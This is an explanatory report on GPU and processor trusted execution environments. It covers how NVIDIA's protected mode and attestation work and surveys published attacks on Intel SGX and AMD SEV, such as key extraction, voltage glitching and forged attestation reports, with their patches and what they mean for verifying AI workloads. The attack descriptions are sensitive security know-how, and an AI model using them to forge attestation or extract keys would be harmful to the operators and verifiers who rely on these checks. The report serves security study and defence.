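# Attacks on GPU and accelerator trusted execution environments, their patches, and what they mean for verification

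## What a GPU's protected mode does and what its attestation proves

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area of a computer that keeps code and data hidden from the machine's owner and operating system. The chip encrypts the area's memory, blocks outside access, and on request signs a report of which device, firmware and software are running. Producing and checking these reports is called attestation. TEEs first appeared in CPUs. NVIDIA later added them to GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, and opened the feature to early users in 2023. A hospital can now rent a GPU in someone else's data centre, run a language model on patient records, and have technical grounds for believing that the data centre's staff cannot read the records.

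Attestation also interests people who want to check how others use AI chips, such as regulators or treaty partners who may never get inside a foreign data centre. A report signed by the hardware could give them evidence about the workloads there without a visit. The reliability of that evidence depends on how hard the hardware's protection is to break. Researchers have broken parts of it many times since 2018, and most of the breaks that affect GPUs were in the host processor, on which the GPU's protection depends.

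### Why a GPU needs a confidential VM

Cloud servers usually run several virtual machines at once, each behaving like a separate computer. The software that runs them is the hypervisor, and on an ordinary server it can read and change everything inside them. A TEE is designed to protect its contents even from a hostile hypervisor. Intel's older TEE, SGX, protects a single program. Its newer one, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine, as does AMD's SEV-SNP. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential VM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik et al., 2025) ran language models in both SGX and TDX and found TDX much easier to work with, although it requires trusting the complete operating system inside the virtual machine. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Moving from SGX to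 TDX makes the TCB larger, and attaching a GPU adds the GPU itself, its firmware and NVIDIA's driver.

NVIDIA's protected mode, which it calls GPU Confidential Computing, works only with a confidential VM. It requires a processor with Intel TDX or AMD SEV, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the company's white paper on its two current generations. The paper recommends the SEV-SNP version of AMD SEV because it also guards against tampering with memory. The mode needs the VM because all code and data start there before going to the GPU. The GPU driver also runs in the VM, so the VM holds a copy of every key that protects traffic between the processor and the GPU, and has full privileges to configure the GPU.

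Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that any compromise of the confidential VM also undermines the GPU's protection. An attacker who can read the VM's memory has the session keys and can decrypt traffic to and from the GPU, even if the GPU itself has no flaw.

Their paper is the most detailed outside account of how the mode works. NVIDIA has published overviews, patents and the source code of its kernel driver, but no full specification, and most of the firmware is closed. So the group, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, added monitoring code to the open driver on a server with AMD processors and eight H100 GPUs. They watched what passed between the driver and the chip and compared what they saw with the patents. They could only infer what happens entirely inside the GPU.

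### From power-on to the first encrypted transfer

The host's administrator switches the protected mode on. Although the administrator is the adversary, this does no harm, because the user later checks the setting through attestation. The switch takes effect when the GPU resets. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), a lock blocks access to the GPU's memory during that reset until firmware has wiped it, so that nobody can recover a previous customer's data.

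Next the GPU starts its firmware in a fixed order. The chip contains several small controllers that handle security, and each stage has to pass a signature check before it runs. On boards that have one, an external Microchip controller checks the first stage. The Foundation Security Processor then verifies its own firmware using code that nobody can change after manufacture. The driver gives this processor the address of another firmware image, along with hashes, public keys and a signature. If the signature is NVIDIA's, the image runs and verifies the main firmware of the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the chip. A third controller, SEC2, starts after that. It decrypts and verifies incoming commands and wipes memory that programs have released. The best evidence Gu and colleagues could find suggests that SEC2 also produces the attestation report, but NVIDIA said in a talk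 that the Foundation Security Processor does this. The discrepancy matters little for security, because both controllers are inside the trusted boundary.

Firmware signing prevents the GPU's owner from loading their own code. The signature does not show that the firmware is recent, because old versions with known vulnerabilities still have valid signatures. The user learns the version only from the attestation report.

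Driver and GPU then agree on keys, using an industry protocol called SPDM. At its core is a Diffie–Hellman exchange, a standard method by which two parties arrive at a shared secret over a line on which anyone may listen. From this one master secret both sides derive separate keys for separate purposes. On an H100 there are 44:

- Six protect traffic with the GPU System Processor, including its commands, memory transfers and fault reports.
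- Six protect traffic to SEC2. Some encrypt data, others authenticate commands.
- The remaining 32 belong to the copy engines, the units that move bulk data. An H100 has eight logical engines, and each needs a key for either direction of travel, once for ordinary programs and once for the operating system's kernel.

When the protected mode is off, the host can read and write the GPU's control registers and memory directly over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its expansion cards. The protected mode blocks this access with a firewall. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the H100's whole 16-megabyte register window in four-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads, with the mode off and then on. With the mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value other than zero and 80.25% returned an error code. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 positions, or 0.02%,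 still returned non-zero values to the host. NVIDIA keeps some registers open for routine management but has not published what each one does, so outsiders cannot tell whether all 1,042 are harmless.

In protected mode, the GPU also restricts several minor routes of access. The server's management controller, which has its own network connection and lets technicians inspect components remotely, receives only general health data about the card. The GPU also disables its debugging port and its performance counters, because someone who could read the counters might infer what it is computing.

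The processor does not let any device, including a GPU, access a confidential VM's private memory. NVIDIA therefore moves data through a staging buffer (its documents say "bounce buffer") in ordinary shared memory, which the VM and the GPU can both access. The hypervisor can read this buffer too, so the driver encrypts the data inside the VM before placing it there. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks it and decrypts it into the protected part of GPU memory. Results return the same way.

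The cipher is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, which attaches a tag to each message that won't match if anyone has altered a bit. It mixes in a number that changes with every message, so identical data is encrypted differently each time it crosses the bus. Each side keeps its own count of these numbers. If an attacker resends a recorded message, the check fails because the receiver's count has moved on. The scheme protects bulk data well, but Gu and colleagues found that some control information still crosses unencrypted.

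Protected mode slows data transfers into and out of the GPU because the data has to be encrypted. Computation inside the GPU runs at full speed because the chip works on plaintext. Nertney put the encrypted transfer rate between the processor and an H100 at roughly 4 gigabytes per second, limited by how fast the processor can encrypt. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured about 10 gigabytes per second on the newer B200. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in showing a small slowdown, but they compared runs on the same machine with the mode on and off and reported the bad cases too. In their tests, well-configured language model serving lost 1 to 3% of its throughput, some unmodified software lost 30 to 40%, and training on eight GPUs took 10 to 13% longer in the better configurations.

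A newer method would remove the staging buffer. Under the TDISP and IDE standards, the PCIe hardware encrypts the link and an approved GPU can access the confidential VM's memory directly. Both the processor and the GPU must support it. Intel calls its version TDX Connect, AMD calls its version SEV-TIO, and NVIDIA lists the option for Blackwell. The Linux kernel gained initial support for link encryption and device authentication only in February 2026, and in June Asad and Grunseid still described the hardware and driver support as not yet shipping on their system.

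### One attestation check, step by step

Suppose a user has rented a confidential VM with an H100 and wants to know, before sending any data, that the GPU is real and in the right state. A verifier checks the evidence for this. It can be a program inside the confidential VM or a remote service such as NVIDIA's.

The check relies on a secret in each chip, a unique private key called the device identity key. NVIDIA burns it into fuses at the factory and, according to Nertney, destroys every other copy during manufacture. NVIDIA also signs a certificate containing the corresponding public key. The GPU signs reports with a second key, the attestation key, rather than with the identity key. Each time it resets, the GPU derives the attestation key pair from its fused secret and measurements (cryptographic hashes) of the firmware it has loaded, so different firmware leads to a different attestation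 key. The identity key signs a certificate for this new pair.

The verifier first chooses a random number of at least 128 bits, called a nonce, and sends it to the GPU. The signed report must contain the same nonce, so the verifier can detect a report recorded earlier.

It then collects five certificates. The GPU supplies the attestation and device identity certificates, and the driver supplies those for the provisioning authority, the chip model and NVIDIA's root. A tampered driver could supply a false root and build a convincing chain beneath it, so the verifier discards the root it receives and uses its own stored copy. It checks each signature in the chain and queries an NVIDIA server to see whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. NVIDIA could use revocation to shut out a chip whose key had leaked. An isolated site can run the whole check locally, but Nertney warns that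 its revocation data may then be out of date.

The verifier then checks the report's signature against the attestation certificate. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. Another block identifies the driver and firmware versions, which the verifier uses to fetch the reference values, NVIDIA's published lists of correct measurements for those versions. NVIDIA signs these lists too, so they have their own certificate chain and revocation lookup. The verifier compares the report's records with the reference values. A mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state, though NVIDIA's service lets a verifier who knows the cause of a particular mismatch set a policy that accepts it.

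If everything agrees, the remote service issues a signed token with an expiry time, and the user can mark the GPU as ready. The driver accepts no work until the user does so. The exception is developer mode, which leaves the performance counters open. NVIDIA (2025) warns in the release notes for its R580 driver that a GPU in this mode starts out marked as ready. Attestation fails for such a GPU, but a user who skips the check may not notice that the GPU is in developer mode.

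A successful check shows that a chip holding a key certified by NVIDIA signed a fresh report, and that the firmware and settings in the report match NVIDIA's list. It does not identify the model on the GPU or the program that loaded it. Any hardware evidence of those comes from the CPU's report on the confidential VM, which contains a measurement of the software loaded at launch. Anyone who wants to know which AI workload ran on a machine therefore depends at least as much on Intel's or AMD's signature as on NVIDIA's. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026) describes its service as checking both reports together, after which the user can release secrets such as the key that decrypts a model's weights.

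Attestation typically happens once, at startup. NVIDIA presents this as an advantage because it adds no delay to individual requests to a running model, but the report then describes the machine only at that moment. The R580 release notes recommend attesting regularly.

The procedure assumes that the private keys are still secret. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign a report containing any measurements they like, and the report will pass the verifier's signature check. A stolen identity key would be worse, because its holder could certify new attestation keys. Revocation helps only after someone notices the theft. Vendors handle firmware flaws through a separate procedure, TCB recovery, which patches machines and lets verifiers distinguish patched machines from unpatched ones.

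### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

Large models do not fit on one GPU, so the links between GPUs, which NVIDIA calls NVLink, need protection too. In 2023, Nertney described encrypted transfers between GPUs for the H100, the first Hopper GPU with the protected mode. The multi-GPU mode that NVIDIA eventually released, Protected PCIe, instead assigns eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches that connect them to a single confidential VM. It encrypts only the traffic with the CPU and leaves data between GPUs unencrypted. NVIDIA gave performance as the reason when it announced the release, and extended attestation to cover the switches. The attestation shows that the switches are genuine and correctly configured, but it does not protect against someone tapping the connections.

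Blackwell, the next generation, can encrypt NVLink traffic, but support arrived in stages. The white paper of August 2025 describes up to eight GPUs in one confidential VM with encrypted links, while the R580 release notes from the same month list a temporary limit of one B200 per confidential VM. By 2026 NVIDIA listed eight-GPU support for its B200 and B300 systems. Asad and Grunseid tested encryption on four B200s and found that it reduced copy-engine bandwidth by about 11% and roughly quadrupled the latency of small writes between GPUs.

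The sources disagree about whether protected mode encrypts the memory of Blackwell GPUs. These GPUs keep their working data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor die in the same package. Nertney says the H100 does not encrypt HBM because common physical tools, such as interposers (small circuit boards that an attacker puts between two components to watch or alter the traffic), cannot reach memory inside the package. Chrapek and colleagues write that Blackwell's B100 adds HBM encryption, but they could not test it because no cloud provider offered a B100 in protected mode at the time. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential AI services, excludes HBM from its list of what protected mode encrypts on GPUs up to and including Blackwell.

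NVIDIA's documents support Tinfoil's account. The 2025 white paper covers both generations and presents encrypted NVLink as a difference between them, but it doesn't mention HBM encryption. The R580 release notes are stronger evidence. They state that traffic to external memory is encrypted on the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory chips lie outside the GPU package. The preceding entry, for the B200, describes the staging buffer in the same way but doesn't mention memory encryption. This omission isn't proof, but NVIDIA would have had good reason to advertise the feature if the B200 had it. The benchmark paper by Asad and Grunseid is imprecise on this point. Its introduction includes GPU memory among the places where data remain encrypted, but its list of the four borders that matter leaves memory out. It is sensible to assume that a B200's HBM holds plaintext.

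Rubin, announced in January 2026, extends the protected mode from one server to a whole rack. VentureBeat reported that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every bus across its 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the NVLink network between them. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page also describes rack-scale protection. A bus in this sense connects separate packages, and neither source mentions HBM, the memory inside the GPU package, so it is unclear whether Rubin encrypts that memory.

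| GPU | Link to processor | Links between GPUs | GPU's own memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Encrypted through staging buffers | In the clear in the eight-GPU mode | HBM in the clear |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Encrypted through staging buffers | Encrypted, up to eight GPUs | HBM in the clear, judging by NVIDIA's documents |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Encrypted through staging buffers | One GPU per confidential VM in the R580 release | External memory encrypted |
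| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted | Encrypted across the rack | Not stated |

### Other accelerators

In practice, GPU TEEs are still mostly NVIDIA's. When Chrapek and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025, they knew of no other accelerator TEE being adopted on a large scale, and they found the H100 version in production at two cloud providers, Microsoft and Google.

AMD contributes to confidential computing mainly on the host side, through SEV-SNP and the newer SEV-TIO, which is used to attach devices. VentureBeat compares NVIDIA's racks with Helios, AMD's competing product, and says that NVIDIA builds confidential computing into every component, whereas AMD prioritizes open interconnect standards. This is not evidence that AMD's GPUs have a comparable protected mode.

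Intel's recent server processors contain units for matrix arithmetic, the main operation in a neural network, and these work inside a TDX confidential VM. Chrapek and colleagues used them to run Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters without a GPU. On a single processor socket, the protection reduced throughput by around 5 to 11%. For small models and light loads, this approach was cheaper than renting a protected H100. It also avoids the problem of unencrypted GPU memory, but it is far too slow for the workloads that most AI verification proposals cover.

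The remaining designs come from research. Vaswani and colleagues published one in 2023 for the IPU, an AI processor made by the British company Graphcore, and others have proposed TEEs for the neural processing units found in smaller devices. Academic work on protecting GPUs goes back at least to Graviton in 2018, which required changes to the GPU's command processor. Its designers could not change NVIDIA's closed hardware, so they evaluated the design in emulation.

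### What the vendor promises to resist

NVIDIA's stated threat model assumes a strong adversary. As Gu and colleagues describe it for a real server, the adversary may have physical access to the machine and control its boot firmware, operating system, hypervisor and attached devices. They may also record and alter traffic between the processor and the GPU, load different firmware onto the card, move it from one confidential VM to another, or pull it out of its slot. The protected mode is meant to keep data secret and unaltered against all of these attacks, but not to keep the machine running. An owner can always cut the power or block the network, so in verification an owner can always decline to produce a report.

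The white papers divide physical attacks into "basic" ones, which the mode should withstand, and "sophisticated" ones, which NVIDIA excludes, but they define neither term. Their example of a basic attack is placing an interposer on the PCIe bus or the server's DDR memory, from which the attacker should learn nothing. Gu and colleagues give as out-of-scope examples opening the chip package to probe its internal connections or the HBM, which has a high chance of destroying the chip. Many laboratory techniques fall between these two cases, and a verifier cannot tell from the documents which side NVIDIA would put them on.

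Whether the H100's unencrypted HBM counts as a weakness depends on where the security boundary is drawn. Tinfoil describes confidential computing as assuming that an adversary can read and write anything outside the die, the single piece of silicon that does the computing. The H100 falls short of that standard because its HBM consists of separate dies, but it meets NVIDIA's own standard, which draws the boundary around the whole package. A customer worried about a dishonest technician may reasonably accept NVIDIA's boundary. It is harder to accept when the suspected party is a government that owns the data centre, has a semiconductor laboratory, and can afford to destroy several GPUs to succeed once.

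The promise about DDR memory has a different weakness, because NVIDIA has no hardware on that bus. The memory modules connect to the host processor, and the 2025 white paper leaves their protection to "facilities provided by the CPU vendors". Intel's and AMD's memory encryption therefore determines whether an attacker with an interposer on the bus can learn anything, including the keys that protect the GPU's traffic.

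## How processor enclaves were broken and patched before GPUs had them, 2018 to 2022

Researchers broke Intel's and AMD's processor TEEs repeatedly in the five years before NVIDIA opened its protected mode to users. These attacks matter for GPUs because a GPU's protected mode depends on the host processor's TEE, and because Intel and AMD still patch their TEEs the way they settled on in those years. Patching a TEE is harder than patching ordinary software because the fix must also give a remote verifier a way to tell which machines have it.

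### Foreshadow

An enclave is an area of memory that Intel's SGX protects. To get an attestation report, an enclave passes its measurement to the Quoting Enclave, an Intel program that signs the report with the machine's attestation key. Only the Quoting Enclave has access to that key, so anyone who can read its memory can take the key and forge reports.

*Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) did this on ordinary Intel Core processors, using only software. The attack exploits speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it finishes checking whether the program is allowed to run them. If the check fails, the processor discards the results, but traces of the data remain in its cache, the small, fast memory beside each core, and a program can detect them by timing its own memory accesses. The affected chips executed speculatively even on enclave data,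 if the data was already in the innermost cache.

An attacker who controlled the operating system could bring an enclave's data into the cache even if the enclave never ran, because SGX lets the operating system move enclave pages out of protected memory and back in. Developers had no defence, because the attack worked even on enclaves whose code had no flaws.

Intel confirmed that the flaw affected all its Core processors with SGX (then the Skylake and Kaby Lake generations) but not its Atom chips. A team at KU Leuven had reported it on 3 January 2018, and a second team did so independently on 23 January. When the flaw became public in August, Intel already had new microcode, the firmware that implements part of a processor's instruction set.

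Van Bulck and colleagues used the stolen key to sign reports for a program that ran outside SGX under their complete control, and a remote party accepted the reports. They could also extract the keys that enclaves use to encrypt stored data, so an attacker could alter that data without the owner noticing. The attack was unlikely to leave traces in ordinary log files.

SGX's use of group signatures made the damage worse. To protect privacy, these signatures prove that a genuine Intel processor signed a report without revealing which one. A verifier therefore could not identify the compromised machine, and Van Bulck and colleagues concluded that one compromised machine was enough to erode trust in all of SGX.

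More leaks followed almost every year. *SoK* (better known as SGX.Fail), a survey that Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues first released in 2022, sorts them by what each one exposed. The table lists the main ones up to 2022.

| Attack on Intel SGX | Year | What leaked | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | 2018 | Enclave memory and processor registers | New microcode |
| Microarchitectural data sampling | 2019 | Data passing through internal buffers | New microcode |
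| Plundervolt, V0LTpwn | 2019 | Encryption keys, through errors that software caused by changing the voltage | Microcode that blocks the voltage controls |
| CacheOut | 2020 | Enclave memory and registers | New microcode |
| CrossTalk | 2020 | Keys and random numbers, from one core to another | New microcode |
| PLATYPUS | 2020 | Encryption keys, through the processor's power readings | Microcode that restricts the readings |
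| VoltPillager | 2021 | Encryption keys, through wires attached to the voltage regulator's control line | None |
| ÆPIC Leak | 2022 | Enclave memory and registers | New microcode |

Some fixes also required the owner to turn off Hyper-Threading, which lets two programs share a core. VoltPillager has no fix because it requires physical tampering, which is outside SGX's threat model.

### TCB recovery, step by step

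New microcode stops a leak, but keys stolen before the update still produce valid signatures. Anati (2016) presented Intel's procedure for this problem, in *SGX TCB Recovery*, at a workshop twenty months before Foreshadow. It works as follows.

1. Intel releases corrected microcode and raises its security version number. This number goes up only when security changes, so several ordinary releases may share it.
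2. The machine loads the microcode and restarts. As it starts, the processor derives keys from a secret in its fuses together with the security version number. It can compute the keys for its current number and for lower ones, but not for higher ones. A patched machine can still open its old files, while an unpatched machine cannot produce the new keys.
3. The machine uses its new keys to prove to Intel which version it runs, and Intel issues new attestation credentials for that version.
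4. Intel publishes new signed tables that give the security status of each combination of versions.
5. The verifier checks the signature on a report, looks up the versions in the table and gets an answer such as "up to date" or "out of date".

Intel's service also returns intermediate statuses. It returns "configuration needed" for a patched machine that, for example, still has Hyper-Threading on. Another status means the enclave's own code needs extra protection. The service does not report whether the code has that protection, so the verifier has to know the program and judge for itself.

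The restart in the second step caused much of the trouble. A machine can load microcode at any time, but an enclave that started under the flawed version may already have leaked its secrets. SGX attestation therefore reflects the oldest microcode that has run any enclave since the machine started, as Intel (2021) explains in a white paper on runtime updates. On machines that used the group signatures, the processor also fixed its version number before the operating system loaded, so the update had to come from the motherboard's maker through the BIOS, the motherboard's startup firmware. The white paper describes a new instruction that lets a running server raise its version number once the administrator has shut down every enclave and cleared their memory, although some microcode still takes full effect only when the BIOS loads it.

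The vendor can also delay the fourth step on purpose. Intel warns that if it changed the status of unpatched machines on the day of disclosure, a service might have to turn away a large share of its users. It therefore allows a grace period, now twelve months for its default tables. A verifier that relies on those tables accepts machines with a publicly known flaw until the period ends.

### Why AMD tied its keys to firmware versions

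On AMD's first processors with SEV, the keys did not depend on the firmware version, and a firmware patch could not restore trust in a machine. SEV relies on the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate core inside the CPU that manages virtual machines' memory keys and takes part in attestation. This core starts from code in read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can change after manufacture. The ROM code loads a small operating system from a flash chip on the motherboard and checks AMD's signature on it. That operating system loads and checks the SEV firmware.

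Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, studied the first generation of AMD's EPYC server processors, known as Naples. They found a flaw in how the small operating system checked signatures, which let them run their own SEV firmware. AMD had already patched the flaw, but the ROM code accepted every version AMD had signed, so they could reinstall the vulnerable one. This required write access to the motherboard's firmware, which an attacker could get by attaching a device to the flash chip or, on some boards, remotely through the manufacturer's update tool. They used this method to extract the chip endorsement key, which SEV's attestation depends on, from three processors.

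The processor computed this key from the secret in its fuses and nothing else:

key = KDF(fused secret)

A key derivation function (KDF) is a one-way computation that turns a secret into a key. The chip's KDF did not take the firmware version as an input, so a key extracted under old firmware remained valid for the life of the chip. A cloud provider with such a key could run a customer's virtual machine unencrypted and still pass attestation.

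The key also worked against fully patched machines. SEV lets a host move a virtual machine to another host if the customer's policy permits it, and the sending host first checks the receiver's endorsement key. An administrator with a key from any Naples processor could pose as the receiver, and the sending host would then send the virtual machine's memory in a form the administrator could decrypt.

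AMD told Buhren and colleagues that it could change the signing key that the ROM code accepts, which would lock out the old firmware. They examined ten firmware images from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done so. Even if AMD had changed the signing key, previously extracted keys would still have worked, and customers could not have checked which firmware a host was running.

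Their proposal was to put the versions into the computation:

secret 1 = KDF(operating system version, fused secret)

secret 2 = KDF(SEV firmware version, secret 1)

key = KDF(secret 2)

Each stage of the startup receives only the secret meant for it, so a flaw in the SEV firmware would not expose the secret fused into the chip. The customer asks AMD's server for the certificate for a particular chip and particular firmware versions. A key that an attacker extracted under old firmware does not match the certificate for newer firmware.

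AMD adopted a similar scheme for SEV-SNP. Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, worked out its details by decrypting and analysing the firmware. The processor starts with a secret for version 255, the highest possible, and applies the hash function SHA-384 once for every step down:

secret for version v − 1 = SHA-384(secret for version v)

To get the secret for version 3, for example, the processor hashes 252 times. One more hash gives the secret for version 2, but nobody can feasibly reverse the function to get the secret for version 4. The processor repeats this for each component with a version number, including the small operating system, the SEV firmware and the microcode, and turns the result into the signing key. If attackers steal a key through a firmware flaw, AMD raises the version number, and customers who insist on the new version reject the stolen key.

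### An attack that AMD could not patch

The scheme depends on the ROM code never running firmware without a valid signature. Buhren and Krachenfels bypassed that check without exploiting a software flaw. They briefly lowered the processor's supply voltage while the ROM code was checking the public key used to verify firmware. Such a dip, called a voltage glitch, can make a processor miscalculate or skip an instruction. Occasionally the glitch made the ROM code accept the researchers' own public key, and it then accepted firmware they had signed.

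With the final settings, between one and two attempts in a thousand succeeded. The equipment restarted the machine automatically after each failure, and a success took an average of 13.5 minutes on a Zen 1 processor and 46.5 minutes on a Zen 3. The equipment cost about $40, and the attack worked on all three generations of EPYC processors that then supported SEV (Zen 1, 2 and 3). The attacker needed physical access to a processor, but not necessarily the one in the victim's server. An attacker could buy a processor, extract its key in private and use the key against virtual machines elsewhere.

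The versioned keys did not help, because the ROM code reads the version number from the header of the firmware it loads, and the attackers now wrote that header. They set the number to 255, and the ROM code passed their firmware the secret at the top of the chain. They used it to compute their Zen 3 processor's signing keys for every possible combination of versions, including ones AMD had not yet released, so a verifier that required the latest firmware would have accepted their forgeries.

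AMD acknowledged the findings but issued no official statement. Since nobody can update the ROM, Buhren and Krachenfels judged SEV's attestation broken on all three generations. A verifier who took the attack seriously could only refuse those processors or rely on somebody to guard them.

For future chips, they suggested deriving the key from a hash of the firmware instead of its version number. An attacker who got false firmware past the signature check would then receive a secret tied to that firmware, which would match no certificate from AMD. However, every update, even one unrelated to security, would change the key, and AMD's support for going back to older versions would no longer work. They also recommended repeating critical checks in the ROM code and adding circuits that detect voltage glitches, such as a design that NVIDIA had described in a patent document. They warned that a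 given detector might still miss some glitches.

### How long services trusted vulnerable machines

A patch protects a service only after machines have installed it and verifiers reject those that have not. The exposure window runs from when a break is first possible until verifiers reject every unpatched machine. Van Schaik and colleagues measured part of this window by collecting every BIOS update they could find from six computer and motherboard makers and searching the files for microcode that fixed six well-known SGX flaws.

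The typical maker took a median of 52 days after public disclosure to release a patch. HP's median was 25 days and Lenovo's was 125. The true delays were probably longer, because the calculation leaves out products that never received a patch, and owners usually have to install a BIOS update by hand. Microsoft distributed fixes for half the flaws through Windows within a week, but these loaded too late in startup to raise the security version number, so the machines still failed attestation as out of date.

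Some of the delay came from Intel. On 9 August 2022 it disclosed a group of flaws that included ÆPIC Leak, in which certain reads returned leftover data from inside the processor. Two months later, Intel's attestation service still gave affected machines its best rating. Intel planned to complete the recovery by 7 March 2023, almost seven months after the disclosure. After van Schaik and colleagues reported what they had been able to do in the meantime, Intel brought the date forward to 29 November 2022 for some machines, but popular servers and desktops had to wait until January 2023.

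They had broken the privacy of Secret Network, a blockchain that ran its programs inside SGX enclaves to keep users' transactions confidential. The network had a market value of about $150 million in October 2022. Every participating machine held the same 32-byte secret, the consensus seed, from which the network derived its encryption keys. The seed had not changed since launch. A new machine received it after passing attestation, without the large deposit required to propose blocks.

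Users believed ÆPIC Leak did not affect the network, because the network's documentation called for server hardware that the published attack had not covered. Van Schaik and colleagues bought an HPE server with a Rocket Lake processor, a type that nobody had yet attacked in this way, and registered it. Intel's service rated it as trusted, and the network sent it the seed. The enclave encrypted the seed and stored it on disk. The researchers interrupted the enclave while it was preparing the decryption key and read part of the key material from the processor. They could calculate the rest because the AES cipher expands its key in a way that repeats information.

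Anyone with the seed could decrypt every transaction since the launch and reconstruct all users' confidential balances. They could not use it to steal funds, because the blockchain's consensus did not depend on SGX. For ethical reasons, the researchers decrypted only their own transactions. The network blocked new registrations, then excluded affected processor types and moved to a new seed. This protected later transactions, but earlier ones stayed exposed. Blockworks' *Secret Network Crypto Transactions Not So Secret After All* reported the researchers' warning that nobody could know how many people had already decrypted them.

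The survey's other case was CyberLink's PowerDVD, the only licensed program for playing ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC, which used SGX to hide the discs' decryption keys. CyberLink chose to have its verification server accept machines that Intel had rated as out of date, probably because it could not expect ordinary customers to update their BIOS. Van Schaik and colleagues used Foreshadow, an attack that had been public for years, to extract the attestation key from an unpatched Skylake laptop processor, then forged a report with that key. The server sent them the Blu-ray keys, and they played a disc on a Linux computer without SGX.

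A stricter policy would have stopped the attack on PowerDVD but not the one on Secret Network, where Intel's answer did not match what Intel had disclosed. The survey advises services to prepare for such periods by using many separate keys instead of one master key, and by restricting who may join while a known flaw is open. The advice also applies to GPU servers. A company that releases the same decryption key for its model weights to every server that passes attestation has Secret Network's problem, because an attacker who breaks one server gets the key that protects the weights on all of them.

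### What GPU designers could have learned

NVIDIA's protected mode avoids one of AMD's mistakes by making the GPU's attestation key depend on the loaded firmware, much as Buhren and Krachenfels had proposed. Reinstalling old firmware therefore gains an attacker less than it did on Naples. But a stolen device identity key would still work after any firmware update, as with AMD's first endorsement keys.

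Dependence on the host was a design choice. Two months after Foreshadow became public, *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) had proposed an alternative, a GPU that would isolate a user's work from all other software on the host, including the operating system, hypervisor and GPU driver. The design required no changes to existing processors or to the GPU's computing cores. Its estimated slowdown was 17 to 33%, mostly from encrypting and decrypting traffic to and from the GPU.

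Unlike NVIDIA's protected mode, Graviton would have kept a large and complicated driver out of the TCB. The host processor would still have been partly in the TCB when the user's program ran on it, because the program needs a key to encrypt data for the GPU, and an attack like Foreshadow could read that key from the processor's cache. In *Telekine* (2020), Hunt, Jia and colleagues objected that the GPU TEE proposals of the time did not deal with side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from timing and other indirect signs. Many of the proposals also needed new hardware, which, as Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) noted, takes a long time to reach production.

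## What researchers found inside NVIDIA's first protected GPUs, 2023 to 2026

Because NVIDIA makes its own chips, it could build the hardware support that academic designers had only been able to propose. It released the H100's protected mode in 2023, and customers can run their existing programs in it unchanged. To make that possible, NVIDIA kept the many older ways a driver and a GPU exchange data and protected each one separately. Gu and colleagues looked for gaps in this protection and found that the server's owner can still read some information about the traffic and may be able to alter some of it. They did not extract any key, model or user data.

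### The test machine

The test server had two AMD EPYC 9634 processors with SEV-SNP enabled and eight H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Gu and colleagues used two confidential VMs, each with a single GPU attached. One ran version 550.54.15 of NVIDIA's driver and the other ran 570.86.15. The GPU firmware was version 96.00.61.00.01, which is below the minimum for NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode, so the experiments did not cover traffic between GPUs. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* for the R580 driver specify firmware 96.00.D9 or later on an H100. An up-to-date server therefore runs newer firmware than the test server did, and NVIDIA may have closed some of the gaps since. Gu and colleagues still listed all of the gaps when they revised their paper for a 2026 conference.

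The researchers had added logging to the open kernel driver, but they could not do the same with CUDA, NVIDIA's closed software for running general programs on a GPU. CUDA encrypts data using the public OpenSSL library, so they replaced that library with a modified copy that recorded every call. They also examined the VM's shared memory from the hypervisor, which showed them what a hostile owner of the host machine would see.

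Gu and colleagues also scanned the GPU's control registers from the owner's point of view. Almost every register returned zero, so an attacker could not read its contents or tell whether it was blocked or did not exist. But 1,042 positions still returned values, and the researchers called on NVIDIA to explain what these positions do and why the host needs them.

### Six paths between the processor and the GPU

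Gu and colleagues identified six paths through the shared memory between a confidential VM and its GPU, each with its own format and protection.

The driver sends commands to the GPU System Processor, the controller that manages the chip, through a queue in shared memory and receives replies through a second queue. The researchers logged this traffic and identified the commands using 1,588 command codes from NVIDIA's development kit. NVIDIA encrypts the contents of each message but leaves the surrounding metadata in plaintext. The hypervisor can read a message's sequence number and size, and the pointers that mark which message comes next. It can also find the queues, because the table that holds their addresses begins with its own address, which makes it easy to recognise.

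An owner who watches the queues can tell when the driver issues commands, and can often identify a long message's command from its size. Changing the pointers could do more harm, because the controller might skip a command, repeat one or run several in the wrong order. The owner still cannot write a new command without the encryption key. Gu and colleagues do not report changing the pointers on a running workload, so it is unclear how far the GPU's other checks would limit the damage.

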